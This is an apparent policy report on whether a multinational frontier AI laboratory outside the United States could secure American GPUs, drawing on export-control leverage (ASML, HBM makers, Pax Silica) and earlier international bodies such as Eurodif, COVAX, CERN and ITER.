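If a frontier laboratory has to use American chips until about 2029, its members could try to bargain for them. Likely members host companies that the United States needs: ASML and its optics supplier Zeiss in Europe, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and the memory makers SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea. The argument for leverage is that these members' governments can trade continued supply for chips, because they could act together and withholding supplies would hurt the United States more than it hurt them.

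The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman set out the theory behind this in "Weaponized Interdependence" (2019). They argue that worldwide networks of finance, data and production tend to form around a few hubs. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). One of their examples is SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries messages between banks. American officials searched its records after the attacks of September 2001, and SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under American and European pressure. Farrell and Newman add that a state can use a hub it hosts in these ways only if it has laws and agencies that can make the company obey.

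### Who controls an EUV machine?

The United States needs these suppliers, because no American company makes EUV machines and Micron could not replace both South Korean memory makers. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), American technology companies also buy measuring equipment, wafers and chipmaking materials from Europe, Japan and South Korea.

But EUV machines are partly American. Casteels (2026), in *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*, points out that ASML builds the light source in San Diego, in a division that grew out of the American company Cymer. The optics come from Zeiss in Germany, and other precision parts from the United States, Japan and Taiwan. The foreign direct product rule therefore lets Washington claim control over where ASML's machines go.

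That rule lets the US government stop a shipment, but it can't force ASML to ship a machine or a Dutch minister to license one. If the Netherlands refused to supply Intel's factories, the US government could stop the light sources from leaving California, and ASML couldn't then finish machines for anyone, including TSMC. EUV production therefore depends on both governments allowing it.

The balance of bargaining power could shift over time. Mint's *Has China obtained the world’s most important machine?* reports that some European officials and executives think the Trump administration is trying to push ASML to move more of its business to America.

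### Could the governments and companies act together?

The Dutch government decides on export licences for ASML, and the German government on those for Zeiss. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that the lack of a cohesive European chip policy weakens Europe's bargaining position. The EU has had an anti-coercion instrument in force since December 2023, which allows it to restrict exports when another country uses trade to force a policy change. A qualified majority of member states can trigger it, so no single government has a veto. But the instrument is meant for responding to pressure and would be hard to use for making an opening demand.

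The Match Act, the American bill on chipmaking equipment for China, has tested European unity. It would give allies such as the Netherlands and Japan a deadline to match American controls on selling and servicing deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the generation before EUV. If they missed it, the United States would impose its own controls on their companies. According to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Dutch government told Politico that extending American controls to allies' companies in this way was unacceptable between partners.

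Other Europeans backed the Dutch. *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies’ expense*, in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper that relays Western news agencies, quotes EU trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič as saying that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". France's trade minister said all EU instruments remained available but Paris would not "react impulsively". No European minister seems to have publicly threatened to withhold machines from American factories. Eastland reports that by early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the defence package anyway.

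The companies would be reluctant to help. ASML made less than 1 percent of its 2025 revenue in Europe, so if a government withheld its machines to gain bargaining power, the lost orders would come almost entirely from customers elsewhere. ASML is already fighting to keep its Chinese customers. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) cites a warning from ASML's chief financial officer that losing the right to service machines in China would cut revenue by 14 to 15 percent and operating income by 16 to 17 percent. The company would be unlikely to accept losing its American customers as well.

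SK Hynix is building a packaging plant in Indiana, and Samsung has a foundry in Texas. The South Korean government could order both companies to stop exports, but they would then be breaking long-term contracts while owning valuable property under the jurisdiction of American courts.

### Who would feel it first?

| What members withhold | When American companies would feel it | What it would cost the members |
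|---|---|---|
| New EUV machines | Years, because installed machines keep working | ASML's sales, and later a smaller supply of chips for everyone |
| Service on installed machines | Perhaps 12 to 18 months | ASML's service income, and output at TSMC if the stop extends to Taiwan |
| HBM | Weeks or months, when stocks run out | SK Hynix's and Samsung's best customers, and the laboratory's own GPUs |

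Evidence on the first two rows comes from China. According to IO+, the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, but yields (the share of chips that work) at Chinese factories would fall within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance. EUV machines are more complicated, so they might deteriorate sooner.

ASML is unusually well placed to withdraw service. The company told American officials that it knows where all 340 of its EUV machines are, according to Hindustan Times' *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?*. It monitors them online, and its own engineers handle the components it ships. So it has both powers that Farrell and Newman describe. But servicing and upgrades brought in €3.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than a quarter of its sales, according to Global Times' *Dutch pushback over proposed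 US curbs on ASML*.

Withholding high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would work much faster. Nvidia's data-centre sales came to about $107 billion in the quarter to October 2026, or $8 billion a week, and nearly all of those systems need HBM. A South Korean embargo would threaten most of that income as soon as stocks ran out. It would also stop production of the GPUs that the laboratory wanted to buy, causing a worldwide shortage. American developers' computing capacity would stop growing too, so the laboratory wouldn't fall further behind, but it still wouldn't get the chips it needed.

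A service stop confined to American factories would avoid some of this harm, but it would barely affect Nvidia's processors, most of which TSMC makes in Taiwan. It would also be too slow. If the US government responded by blocking new GPUs, a laboratory that had started with as much computing as the leader would, at recent growth rates, have only a quarter as much as the leader after 18 months. By then the American factories might only just be starting to have problems.

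Washington could also respond outside the chip trade. Brookings expects that even if a middle-power project is carefully presented, Washington will threaten licence conditions on GPUs, stricter terms in cloud contracts, or measures under Section 232, a law that allows tariffs on national-security grounds. It also expects the United States to use its security relationships.

Security is probably the members' greatest weakness. The United States keeps tens of thousands of troops in Japan and South Korea, and European armies rely on American intelligence. In March 2025 Washington stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine, and resumed about a week later when Kyiv accepted a ceasefire proposal. South Korea could seriously damage American AI companies within months, but it would have to risk its main protection against North Korea, and it's very hard to imagine a government doing that for a research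 laboratory.

### How such leverage has worked in practice

The Netherlands and Japan have more often faced pressure than applied it. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion newsletter by Amuse on X, describes an example from Trump's first term. Washington could not block ASML's sale of an EUV machine to a Chinese customer because the machine contained too little American technology. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the matter with the Dutch prime minister, and the licence lapsed in 2019.

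In January 2023, Japan and the Netherlands agreed to restrict more chipmaking equipment. Japan's controls took effect that July and the Dutch ones in September. The United States then began requiring its own licences for exports of two older ASML machines, until the Dutch updated their rules and took over in September 2024. When the United States widened its equipment controls that December, it exempted both countries. They gave up sales in China but kept the right to issue their own licences, which the Match Act now threatens. There is no sign that they received any chips in return.

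China has used its position more successfully, trading rare earths for technology in about three months. On 4 April 2025, in response to American tariffs, it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week in May because it lacked magnets. In June the two governments agreed in London that China would speed up its licences, and in July the United States lifted restrictions on selling chip-design software to China.

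China announced much broader controls that October, covering foreign products with small amounts of Chinese rare earths. After Trump and Xi met on 30 October, China suspended the new controls for a year, and the United States suspended a rule extending its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

China's export restrictions are the best evidence that control over supply can be used to obtain technology, but the laboratory's members would find them difficult to copy. One government controlled the licences, China earned little from the exports compared with the damage caused by withholding them, and China doesn't depend on American protection. If China joined the laboratory, it would bring this bargaining power, but the other members might worry because it works equally well against them.

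The Nexperia dispute turned out badly for a European government. Nexperia, which is based in the Netherlands and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple, cheap chips for cars. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government invoked a 1952 law to take control of major company decisions, because it feared that technology and production would move to China. Four days later China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, which packaged about 70 percent of its chips. Honda had to stop production in Mexico within weeks. China began to grant exemptions in November, and the Dutch suspended their order on 19 November, but Nexperia's European and Chinese operations kept disputing the supply of wafers.

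The Dutch had authority over the headquarters, but China controlled the last step before delivery and could stop deliveries immediately. For accelerators, Taiwan and South Korea are closest to China's position, while the Netherlands is several steps earlier in the supply chain.

Even successful pressure can lose its effect over time. In July 2019, Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea during a political dispute. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, notes that South Korea then built up its own industry to reduce its dependence. The United States would need far longer to replace ASML, but an actual cut-off would give it a strong reason to start.

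### What does Pax Silica promise?

Most of these suppliers' home governments already belong to Pax Silica, an initiative led by the US State Department on AI supply chains, from minerals and energy to chips and models. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) lists seven countries that signed the initiative's declaration at the launch in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. It counts 25 signatories by August 2026, while Brookings counts 24.

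The later members include India, Qatar, the UAE, Germany, Sweden, Finland and the EU, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the Netherlands signed on 23 June, the same week it lobbied Washington over ASML. Taiwan attended the founding summit as a guest.

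The signatories of the *Pax Silica Declaration* say they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. They set no quantities, dates or penalties. They also support cooperation on investment screening and on enforcing each other's technology controls. FGS Global's *The Silicon Curtain* describes Pax Silica as non-binding.

On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) prints in full. The partners were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom. The Netherlands, Germany and the EU did not sign. The signatories agreed on which technologies and infrastructure they should protect, and resolved to set up working groups. One of the five proposed groups would deal with supply chains.

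Pax Silica offers coordination but no chips. The day after Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration, the US Commerce Department released the rule requiring licences for advanced chips going to Singapore. Dutch membership hasn't stopped the Match Act either.

Membership may still bring some advantages. A UAE minister said membership would speed up American reviews of his country's investments and bring access to technology "in a very structured way" (The National, *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica to boost AI goals*, 2026). A working group could also be a convenient place to negotiate a supply agreement.

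Pax Silica could be an inconvenient place to plan a laboratory without the United States. A draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August 2026 and discussed by Brookings, tells governments that they can't combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was an AI organisation that China had founded in July, but the wording is broad enough to cover an independent laboratory. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

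Some critics think Washington asks more of its partners than of itself. Pablo Chavez of the Center for a New American Security, quoted by CEPA, describes the American approach as "discipline for the coalition, carve-outs for Washington," contrasting these demands with the decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China for a 25 percent fee.

### Offering supply instead of threatening to stop it

Brookings argues that middle powers should not use their suppliers to apply pressure, since that would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. Forethought suggests both offers and threats that allies could make. Offers seem much more promising, because they don't require any government to hurt its own companies.

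South Korea could offer the memory for the laboratory's chip order. The 400,000 GPUs in the Centre for Future Generations' proposal would need roughly 1.5 percent of the world's HBM in 2027, about the same as their share of the world's accelerators. Because memory is scarce, other customers would have to give up less if the laboratory brought its own. But SK Hynix has none to spare, so the South Korean government would have to pay for new capacity or persuade another buyer to wait.

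In return, Washington could promise export licences for the finished GPUs. The two sides would do best to exchange in instalments. If Washington licensed the next 100,000 GPUs in return for each quarter's memory, a broken promise would deprive the laboratory of one instalment instead of the whole order. The governments own neither Nvidia nor SK Hynix, so they would also need commercial contracts with delivery dates and prices to back the agreement.

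No governments appear to have signed such an agreement for AI chips. The nearest case may be Nvidia's announcement in October 2025 that it would supply more than 260,000 GPUs to South Korea's government and companies, including Samsung and the group that owns SK Hynix. Nvidia didn't present this as payment for memory, but it had good reasons to please those customers. Chatham House describes another case, in which the UAE used its capital, energy and location to negotiate access to American AI.

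Brookings puts more weight on public purchasing. EU authorities spend about €2 trillion a year, compared with the €10 billion in public money planned for the gigafactories. Under reciprocal procurement, governments would commit a fixed share of their purchases in areas such as telecommunications and critical infrastructure, and open their tenders to each other's companies. World Trade Organization rules limit discrimination against outside suppliers, but they contain security exceptions. Reciprocal procurement would give Japanese and South Korean companies a reason to stay in the coalition and a larger market for their own chips, though it wouldn't directly secure American GPUs.

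Brookings also proposes that members receive computing and intellectual property in proportion to what they contribute, and that large allocations require a supermajority. Under that principle, South Korea could contribute memory instead of cash and receive a larger share of the laboratory's computing.

Co-investment would give suppliers a stake in the laboratory. ASML has put €1.7 billion into the French developer Mistral and owns about 11 percent of it, according to IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026). The two companies are developing European computing capacity for training models, so ASML has some interest in Mistral getting GPUs. But the investment equals only about 5 percent of ASML's annual revenue, and ASML would probably put its machine sales first if they conflicted with it.

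### Should members specialise?

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) presents specialisation as one of four strategies for middle powers. A government would audit its industries, concentrate investment on one or two parts of the AI supply chain, and block foreign takeovers of the most important companies in them. It would then trade what those companies make for guaranteed long-term access to models or computing. Chatham House regards Google's purchase of the British developer DeepMind in 2014 as a warning about selling too early.

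A few billion dollars can make more difference in a narrow field than in a general AI programme. But Chatham House concedes that nobody knows which companies will hold positions like ASML's in the 2030s. ASML was founded in 1984, so a new specialist might take too long to develop to help a laboratory that needs chips in 2028. Existing specialists are useful now, but their governments still face all the difficulties of turning a company's market position into national bargaining power.

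Brookings recommends concentrating on AI for factories, robots and infrastructure, where European, Japanese and South Korean manufacturers have valuable operating data. It favors critical and regulated uses, such as hospitals and electricity grids, because buyers there may reject a Chinese system at any price. The members would struggle in ordinary automation, since China accounted for 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024.

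Industrial data doesn't remove the need for American hardware. Brookings' leading example is Noetra, a Japanese project to build AI models for robots and other machines, which plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs. Washington has little reason to object to such a modest order. A frontier laboratory would want many times more GPUs to compete with the American companies whose models its members could otherwise buy. Those companies might trade access to their models for memory or machines, but they would have much less reason to help equip a rival.

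## What happened to earlier international bodies that depended on foreign equipment?

No group of states has yet tried to equip a frontier AI laboratory, but international bodies have long depended on foreign suppliers for other goods, such as enriched uranium and supercomputers.

### Iran's share in a French uranium plant

In 1973 France, Belgium, Italy, Spain and Sweden founded Eurodif, a company to enrich uranium for nuclear power stations at a plant in southern France. Sweden soon withdrew, and Iran took its place in 1975 through Sofidif, a holding company it owned jointly with France. Iran held 40 percent of Sofidif, which held 25 percent of Eurodif, so Iran's indirect share was 10 percent. The Shah's government also lent about $1 billion for the plant, and in return Iran could buy a tenth of the output.

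The plant opened in 1979, the year of the Iranian revolution. The new government cut back Iran's nuclear programme, stopped its payments and asked for the loan back. France refused to supply any uranium. The two countries argued about the money until 1991, when France agreed to repay about $1.6 billion. Iran kept its shares but never received enriched uranium from the plant.

Iran owned shares, had a purchase right and was owed a large loan, but the plant was in France, so the French government decided what left it. The case is inconclusive because Iran stopped paying first, but Belgium and Spain, which owned shares in the same company and stayed on good terms with France, got their uranium. A state that helped pay for a laboratory's machines in another country would be in a similar position to Iran. If the two states fell out, the host would still have the machines, though the other state's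 shares might entitle it to compensation.

### A satellite for experiments only

France and West Germany agreed in 1967 to build Symphonie, a pair of communications satellites. They planned to launch the satellites on a European rocket, Europa, but it kept failing and its sponsors cancelled it in 1973. The two governments then needed NASA to launch the satellites.

The United States agreed to launch the two Symphonie satellites on condition that France and Germany use them only for experiments and not sell commercial services. A commercial Symphonie would have competed with Intelsat, which the United States dominated. The two governments accepted. NASA launched the satellites in December 1974 and August 1975, and both worked into the 1980s.

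Meanwhile, in 1973, European governments had approved Ariane, a new rocket that France would mostly pay for. The American conditions on Symphonie were probably only one reason for Ariane, though people often explain it as Europe's answer to them. Europe had been trying to build its own launcher for about a decade, but the conditions gave the French a concrete example of the risks of dependence. Ariane first flew on 24 December 1979, and by the late 1980s it was launching about half of the world's commercial satellites.

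The United States sold Europe a launch for Symphonie but restricted how the satellite could be used. It could put similar conditions on chips, for example by licensing them for safety research but not for training models that compete with American ones. Europe escaped such conditions in about six years, with engineers who had already worked on the Europa rocket. In the meantime, it could keep buying American launches for its scientific satellites.

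### COVAX's planned and delivered doses

COVAX, the pooled vaccine buyer, aimed to procure 2 billion doses by the end of 2021, about half of them for developing countries. But many of its supply deals were weak, as the list in *International Collaboration to Ensure Equitable Access to Vaccines for COVID‐19* shows:

| Supplier | Doses | Type of deal |
|---|---|---|
| AstraZeneca | 170 million | Advance purchase agreement |
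| Serum Institute of India | 200 million, with options for up to 900 million more | Agreement |
| Johnson & Johnson | 500 million | Memorandum of understanding |
| Sanofi and GSK | 200 million | Statement of intent |
| Other vaccines in COVAX's research portfolio | Over 1 billion | First right of refusal |

The first two deals look the firmest. Without the options, they cover 370 million doses, about 18 percent of the total. Sanofi and GSK didn't have an approved vaccine until late 2022.

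Richer governments had made firmer deals. *More Pain, More Gain!* counts at least 45 advance purchase agreements that they and a few middle-income countries had signed before 2021, including nine each by the United States and the United Kingdom. According to *Understanding the challenges to COVID-19 vaccines and treatment options*, high-income countries reserved 83 percent of Pfizer's doses and 73 percent of Moderna's, while Pfizer agreed to sell COVAX only 40 million doses.

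COVAX relied heavily on the Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine manufacturer. *Vaccine Development against COVID-19* reports that after a fire in January 2021, the Institute was making roughly 60 million doses a month instead of the expected 100 million. Then infections in India rose sharply, and in late March the Indian government stopped most vaccine exports without formally announcing a ban. COVAX had received 28 million doses from the Institute by then and expected up to 90 million more by the end of April. India didn't resume exports to COVAX until November.

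Early in 2021, COVAX expected nearly 150 million AstraZeneca doses in the first quarter, according to *Public health round-up*. By 8 April it had delivered about 38 million doses of all vaccines. *COVAX and COVID‐19 Vaccine Inequity* puts its deliveries by the end of the year at 957 million, 48 percent of the target and less than a tenth of all doses given worldwide. Contracts reserved a fifth of COVAX's doses for high-income countries, many of which already had their own deals.

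That article blames the richer countries' separate deals most. This is plausible for the year as a whole, but India's export halt probably did more damage in the spring, because COVAX had contracted for those doses and was about to receive them. India participated in COVAX and was due to receive vaccines through it, but its government still put its own patients first, as most governments would have done. For a US-led laboratory, the equivalent would be a law that gave American companies first claim on every chip.

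### The Court and its email

The International Criminal Court in The Hague, which the United States has never joined, relies on American technology companies for its daily work, as *Life under sanctions* describes. In November 2024 the Court's judges issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister. President Trump responded in February 2025 with sanctions that targeted the chief prosecutor, Karim Khan.

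Accounts differ on what happened next to Khan's email. Quell (2025), in *Trump’s sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work*, reported for the Associated Press that Microsoft had cancelled his address and he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Her sources were Court staff, and Microsoft didn't respond to her. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, later denied that the company had ended or suspended its services to the Court, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*.

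Both versions could be true, since Smith was talking about services to the Court and Quell's sources about one man's account. Microsoft has said it was in contact with the Court throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection, without making clear who disconnected him.

Other suppliers' caution may have mattered more than the email, which attracted the most attention. heise online's *Criminal Court* relays AP's report that service providers had restricted their work for the Court because they feared US authorities would target them. Chip distributors have reportedly been just as cautious about the November 2026 rule.

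The Court then decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a European open-source package. Scottish Legal News' *ICC to ditch Microsoft following US sanctions* describes the move as pre-emptive, because the United States was reportedly considering sanctions on the whole Court. The change covers about 1,800 workstations, according to Open Source For You's *International Criminal Court Drops Microsoft 365 For Open Source openDesk Platform* (2025). Switching that many is inconvenient, but openDesk already existed and anyone could install it, whereas a laboratory that lost its Nvidia chips would have no comparable replacement.

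### Supercomputers with conditions attached

Two European organisations have bought American computers successfully for decades. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), funded jointly by its member states, began in 1975 by renting time on a computer from Control Data, an American company. In 1978 it installed its own Cray-1, the ninth Cray had built. According to ECMWF's *The critical role of high-performance computing in medium-range weather forecasting*, later machines came from Fujitsu in 1996, IBM in 2003, Cray again in 2014 and the French company Atos, whose system has been fully operational since 2022.

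The Centre could choose among several manufacturers, so it could leave a supplier that disappointed it. Switching to Fujitsu still meant redesigning ECMWF's forecasting software, because each processor in the new machine had its own memory. The current system comes from Atos, a French company, but uses AMD processors and Nvidia networking and GPUs, so the Centre still depends on American chips.

ECMWF restricts access mainly for its own reasons. Only member states can use its supercomputer, and the *Guidelines on distribution of computer resources* (2025) allot them at least a quarter of it. The published conditions of access limit users to the purposes in ECMWF's founding convention. They contain no rule on nationality or American export controls, though ECMWF's contracts with suppliers might.

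American manufacturers also treated CERN well. Jones (2004), in *Computing at CERN*, recalls that companies such as IBM and DEC kept engineers on site and gave CERN excellent prices. The companies sometimes installed completely new products for free, because physicists tested the machines harder than other customers did. If CERN found a serious software bug in the evening, developers in America might fix it overnight.

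One of CERN's American computers may have come with strict export conditions. Hearns (2018), in *A little Data News*, recalls from his student days at CERN that the US export terms for its Cray X-MP required a locked computer centre with card access, and that users had to sign a promise not to run programs for Russian colleagues. He dates this to 1986 and calls the machine an X-MP-24, but Allaby, Billinge and colleagues (1990), in *CERN Computing Infrastructure*, record an X-MP/48 installed in March 1988. His memory is wrong on some details, and nobody else seems to have published an account of the conditions.

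A similar case at a Dutch university makes his story more believable. When Delft University of Technology bought a Cray T3E in the 1990s, the United States wanted a guarantee that people of certain nationalities would not use it. The Dutch magazine Computable reports that members of parliament asked questions about this. Cray then checked with the US Commerce Department and found that Cray itself had interpreted the terms too strictly, so people from Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria got access. A laboratory with a cautious supplier should therefore ask for the government's own interpretation before it excludes any of its staff.

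These conditions still exist, and today they appear in purchase contracts. The supercomputer LUMI in Finland, which a consortium of European countries runs, forbids its users to violate US export restrictions or sanctions. LUMI (2026) explains that its contracts with American vendors include these restrictions, and that this is how they bind LUMI. Its users also have to confirm that they:

- have no affiliation with organisations operating in sanctioned countries
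- won't use the machine from those countries
- won't send software, results, research data or expertise to countries under export restrictions

NAISS (2026), which runs Sweden's national academic supercomputers, gives the same contractual reason for requiring its users to follow American rules.

This affects any laboratory that plans to start with its members' machines, as EFAI does. If a government contributes hours on a computer like LUMI, the vendor's conditions still apply. A laboratory that used ten national machines might have to follow ten sets of user rules. If China were a member, Chinese researchers might not be able to use some of the machines or take the results home.

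### ITER's parts from rival governments

ITER, the experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, gets most of its equipment from its own members. China, the EU, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States make about 90 percent of their contributions as finished parts rather than money. Each member depends on the others, because the reactor won't work if any member's parts are missing.

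The arrangement has survived serious conflicts. Russia stayed in the project after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, despite European and American sanctions. A ring-shaped magnet nine metres across left St Petersburg by ship that November and reached the site in February 2023. The United States and China have also both stayed in through years of disputes over trade and technology. Domestic politics caused an earlier interruption, when the US Congress cut the American contribution for 2008 from a planned $160 million to about $11 million.

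However, deliveries have been very slow. ITER's managers had planned to switch the reactor on in 2025, but in 2024 they proposed a new schedule that starts research in 2034 and adds about €5 billion to the cost. They blamed the pandemic, the difficulty of making parts that nobody had made before, and defects in delivered components. Sharing out the work made these problems worse. For instance, South Korea and Europe each built sections of the same steel vessel, and engineers had to repair sections whose edges didn't match well enough to weld.

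ITER's members have a good reason to deliver their parts, since a government that withholds its part also wastes its own money. This incentive would be hard to reproduce in an AI laboratory, because no likely member except the United States can contribute leading accelerators in kind, and if one supplier fails to deliver, the laboratory can still train a model with chips from the others.

### Which conditions mattered?

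| Case | Was the supplier's state a member? | Was the good scarce? | Did the body compete with the supplier's side? | Was there an alternative? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran in Eurodif | Yes | Not by the 1980s | No | Few for Iran | Money back, no uranium |
| Symphonie | No | No | Yes, with Intelsat | Not until 1979 | Launched for experiments only |
| COVAX | Some were | Yes | Only with other buyers | Few in 2021 | 48 percent of planned doses |
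| International Criminal Court | No | No | No | Yes, for office software | Lost some services, then began to switch |
| CERN and ECMWF | Mostly not | No | No | Yes | Delivered, sometimes with conditions |
| ITER | Yes | Made to order | No | Rarely | Delivered late |

Six cases can't prove which factor matters most, especially as the bodies differ in so many other ways. But they suggest that having the supplier country as a member isn't enough to secure supply. France and India both failed to supply fellow members of arrangements they belonged to, while CERN and ECMWF bought from American companies for decades even though the United States wasn't a member of either.

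Those two organisations had an easier task than an AI laboratory would. They bought from companies that wanted their business, their work threatened nobody, and they could buy elsewhere. But an organisation can lose services without being a commercial rival. The Court didn't compete with Microsoft or the US government's businesses, but it had angered the US government.

A frontier laboratory without the United States would face both Symphonie's problems and COVAX's. It would need scarce chips from the United States to compete with American companies, and it would have no real alternative until about 2029. None of the six bodies faced all of these problems at once.

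US membership would make the supplier's government a partner, but chips would still be scarce, and American developers might still see the laboratory as a competitor. Such a laboratory would look more like COVAX with India as a participant. If the laboratory included China, the conditions on users that were a nuisance at CERN could exclude one of its main members.

### Chips age faster

CERN kept one of its mainframes, a Control Data 7600, for 12 years. According to Jones, the computing power available to CERN's users doubled about every 3.5 years through most of the mainframe period, a factor of 1.22 a year. ECMWF's computing power has grown almost 30 million times in 50 years, a factor of 1.41 a year. The leading AI clusters have grown by a factor of 2.5 a year.

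If a buyer stopped getting new machines, its old ones would provide this share of what it needed to keep up:

| Computers | Yearly growth | Share after 3 years | After 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN's mainframes | 1.22 times | 55% | 30% |
| ECMWF's supercomputers | 1.41 times | 36% | 13% |
| Leading AI clusters | 2.5 times | 6% | 0.4% |

The comparison is rough, because the first two rows measure growth at one organisation and the last measures growth at the world's leaders. But the difference is large enough that a delay would matter much more for an AI laboratory than it did for Ariane. Ariane first flew six years after it was approved, and Europe could still enter the launch market. An AI laboratory that went six years without new chips would be almost unable to compete.

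Of the earlier goods, vaccines are the most like chips in how they lose value with delay, since a dose prevented more deaths in early 2021 than a year later. Uranium is very different because a power company can store several years of fuel and use it when its supplier fails to deliver. A laboratory could store chips too, but they would lose value in storage. If new chips improve by a factor of 1.6 a year, a chip stored for two years does about 40 percent of the work of a new one.

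## How do plans for a laboratory without the United States handle hardware?

Because chips age quickly, anyone planning a laboratory without the United States has to arrange repeated deliveries from a country that isn't a member. Some authors address this in a couple of endnotes, while others build their strategy around it.

### American chips in the endnotes

Abecassis and colleagues compare four ways for a middle power to get frontier AI. It can import closed models, adopt openly released models, support a national company, or join a multinational partnership. They rate each option on whether it would keep up with the frontier, protect sovereignty and be affordable, and find that only the partnership does well on all three.

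Abecassis and colleagues add that all four options need computing power, which they equate with American GPUs in an endnote. They therefore leave chips out of the comparison, as if every option depended on them equally. But a government that imports a closed model can leave the chips to its supplier, whereas the partnership would have to take delivery of hundreds of thousands of GPUs itself. It would replace dependence on American models with dependence on American chips. That is probably still a good trade, since a supplier can cut off a model in a day, while chips that have arrived keep working for years. But it falls short of the "guaranteed AI access" that Abecassis and colleagues promise the members.

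Their assumptions about the US government are also hard to reconcile. They argue for building models because Washington or Beijing might restrict foreigners' access to the best ones, and they expect security agencies to press for limits on open models too. Yet they assume that Washington will keep allowing chip sales to a project meant to produce equally capable models. Leicht thinks that even the Trump administration, which can be inconsistent, wouldn't restrict exports of frontier models while allowing chip exports to such a project.

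Nearly all of the partnership's computing depends on this assumption. Abecassis and colleagues list 24,000 GPUs already running in Germany's JUPITER, and at least 500,000 that five gigafactories were going to buy. So when they published their memo in November 2025, about 95 percent of these chips were still to come. (They also list France's Alice Recoque and the smaller AI factories, but without chip counts.) Their other arguments depend on new chips to varying degrees:

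| Claimed advantage of middle powers | What would be left if American sales stopped |
|---|---|
| Pooled computing | The machines already installed |
| Pooled talent | Less, because researchers also want access to frontier-scale machines |
| Pooled data | Nearly all of it |
| Bets on new research directions | Small experiments, but few large training runs |
| Demand for reliable AI | The demand, but few chips to serve it |

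In another endnote, Abecassis and colleagues write that reducing the dependency would require members to invest in their own semiconductor industry at the same time. In the main text they would put frontier models first, because sufficiently capable models would speed up progress in the rest of the AI supply chain. Such models could well speed up chip design, which engineers do largely in software. But a foundry takes about five years even on the fast schedule of Japan's Rapidus, and much of that time goes on construction and getting machines to work. The partnership would also need American chips to train the models before they could help replace those chips.

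### One purchase for a CERN for AI

The Centre for Future Generations warns that renting chips from foreign cloud providers could expose Europe to the dependency and security risks already found in the semiconductor supply chain. Buying Nvidia's superchips would avoid reliance on a cloud provider, but the supply chain risks would remain. The Centre would accept equivalent hardware from other makers, though until about 2029 those makers would also be American. It describes the laboratory as a logical continuation of the EU Chips Act, a programme to expand European chipmaking, because Europe needs AI developers as well as chips for them to use. The developers would be in place long before the European chips, since no European-owned foundry is likely to make frontier accelerators this decade.

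The Centre proposes three to ten research programmes on neglected approaches, such as AI systems with mathematical guarantees about what they can do. It doesn't want Europe to compete with American companies at their own methods. It argues that this plan would need more chips rather than fewer, because any method that works will probably have to be scaled up, researchers choose employers partly for the computing power they offer, and several programmes running at once need more chips than one.

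Dividing the chips would slow each programme. If three programmes shared the planned 400,000 GPUs equally, each could finish the earlier example run of 10^27 FLOP in about 87 days. If ten shared them, each would need 290 days. A programme with a promising method would then probably have to borrow chips from the other nine.

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), the Centre's follow-up report, recommends that the laboratory be a Joint Undertaking, a type of body that the EU can create for research under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The first members would be EU and European Economic Area countries and trusted partners such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. Under the rules of late 2026, Nvidia could ship to the likely hosts in this group without a licence, provided that Chinese companies got little of the computing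 power. But the group has no maker of high-bandwidth memory, so it would be in a weak position to bargain if those rules changed.

Petropoulos and colleagues want the institution to buy equipment and hire staff as freely as a start-up, and expect it to fail if traditional procurement rules constrain it. Its legal form, a Joint Undertaking, won't guarantee that freedom. EuroHPC has the same form, and it took about 32 months to get JUPITER from tender to inauguration.

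The most sensitive research would take place in one central, secure facility. Other programmes could work through universities and companies across Europe and use several computing hubs, which would let more member countries host part of the laboratory. This fits the technical constraints fairly well, since small experiments lose little by being spread across sites.

Hardware is one of the institution's four research areas. Petropoulos and colleagues suggest work on energy-efficient chips, sensors with built-in AI, and tamper-resistant features that help verify how people use AI chips. This research wouldn't supply the machines that the other three areas need, but in the long run it might lead to an alternative. Petropoulos and colleagues point out that researchers hesitate to write algorithms for chips that don't exist, while engineers have little reason to build chips that no algorithm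 uses. A laboratory that employed both groups could develop chips and algorithms together.

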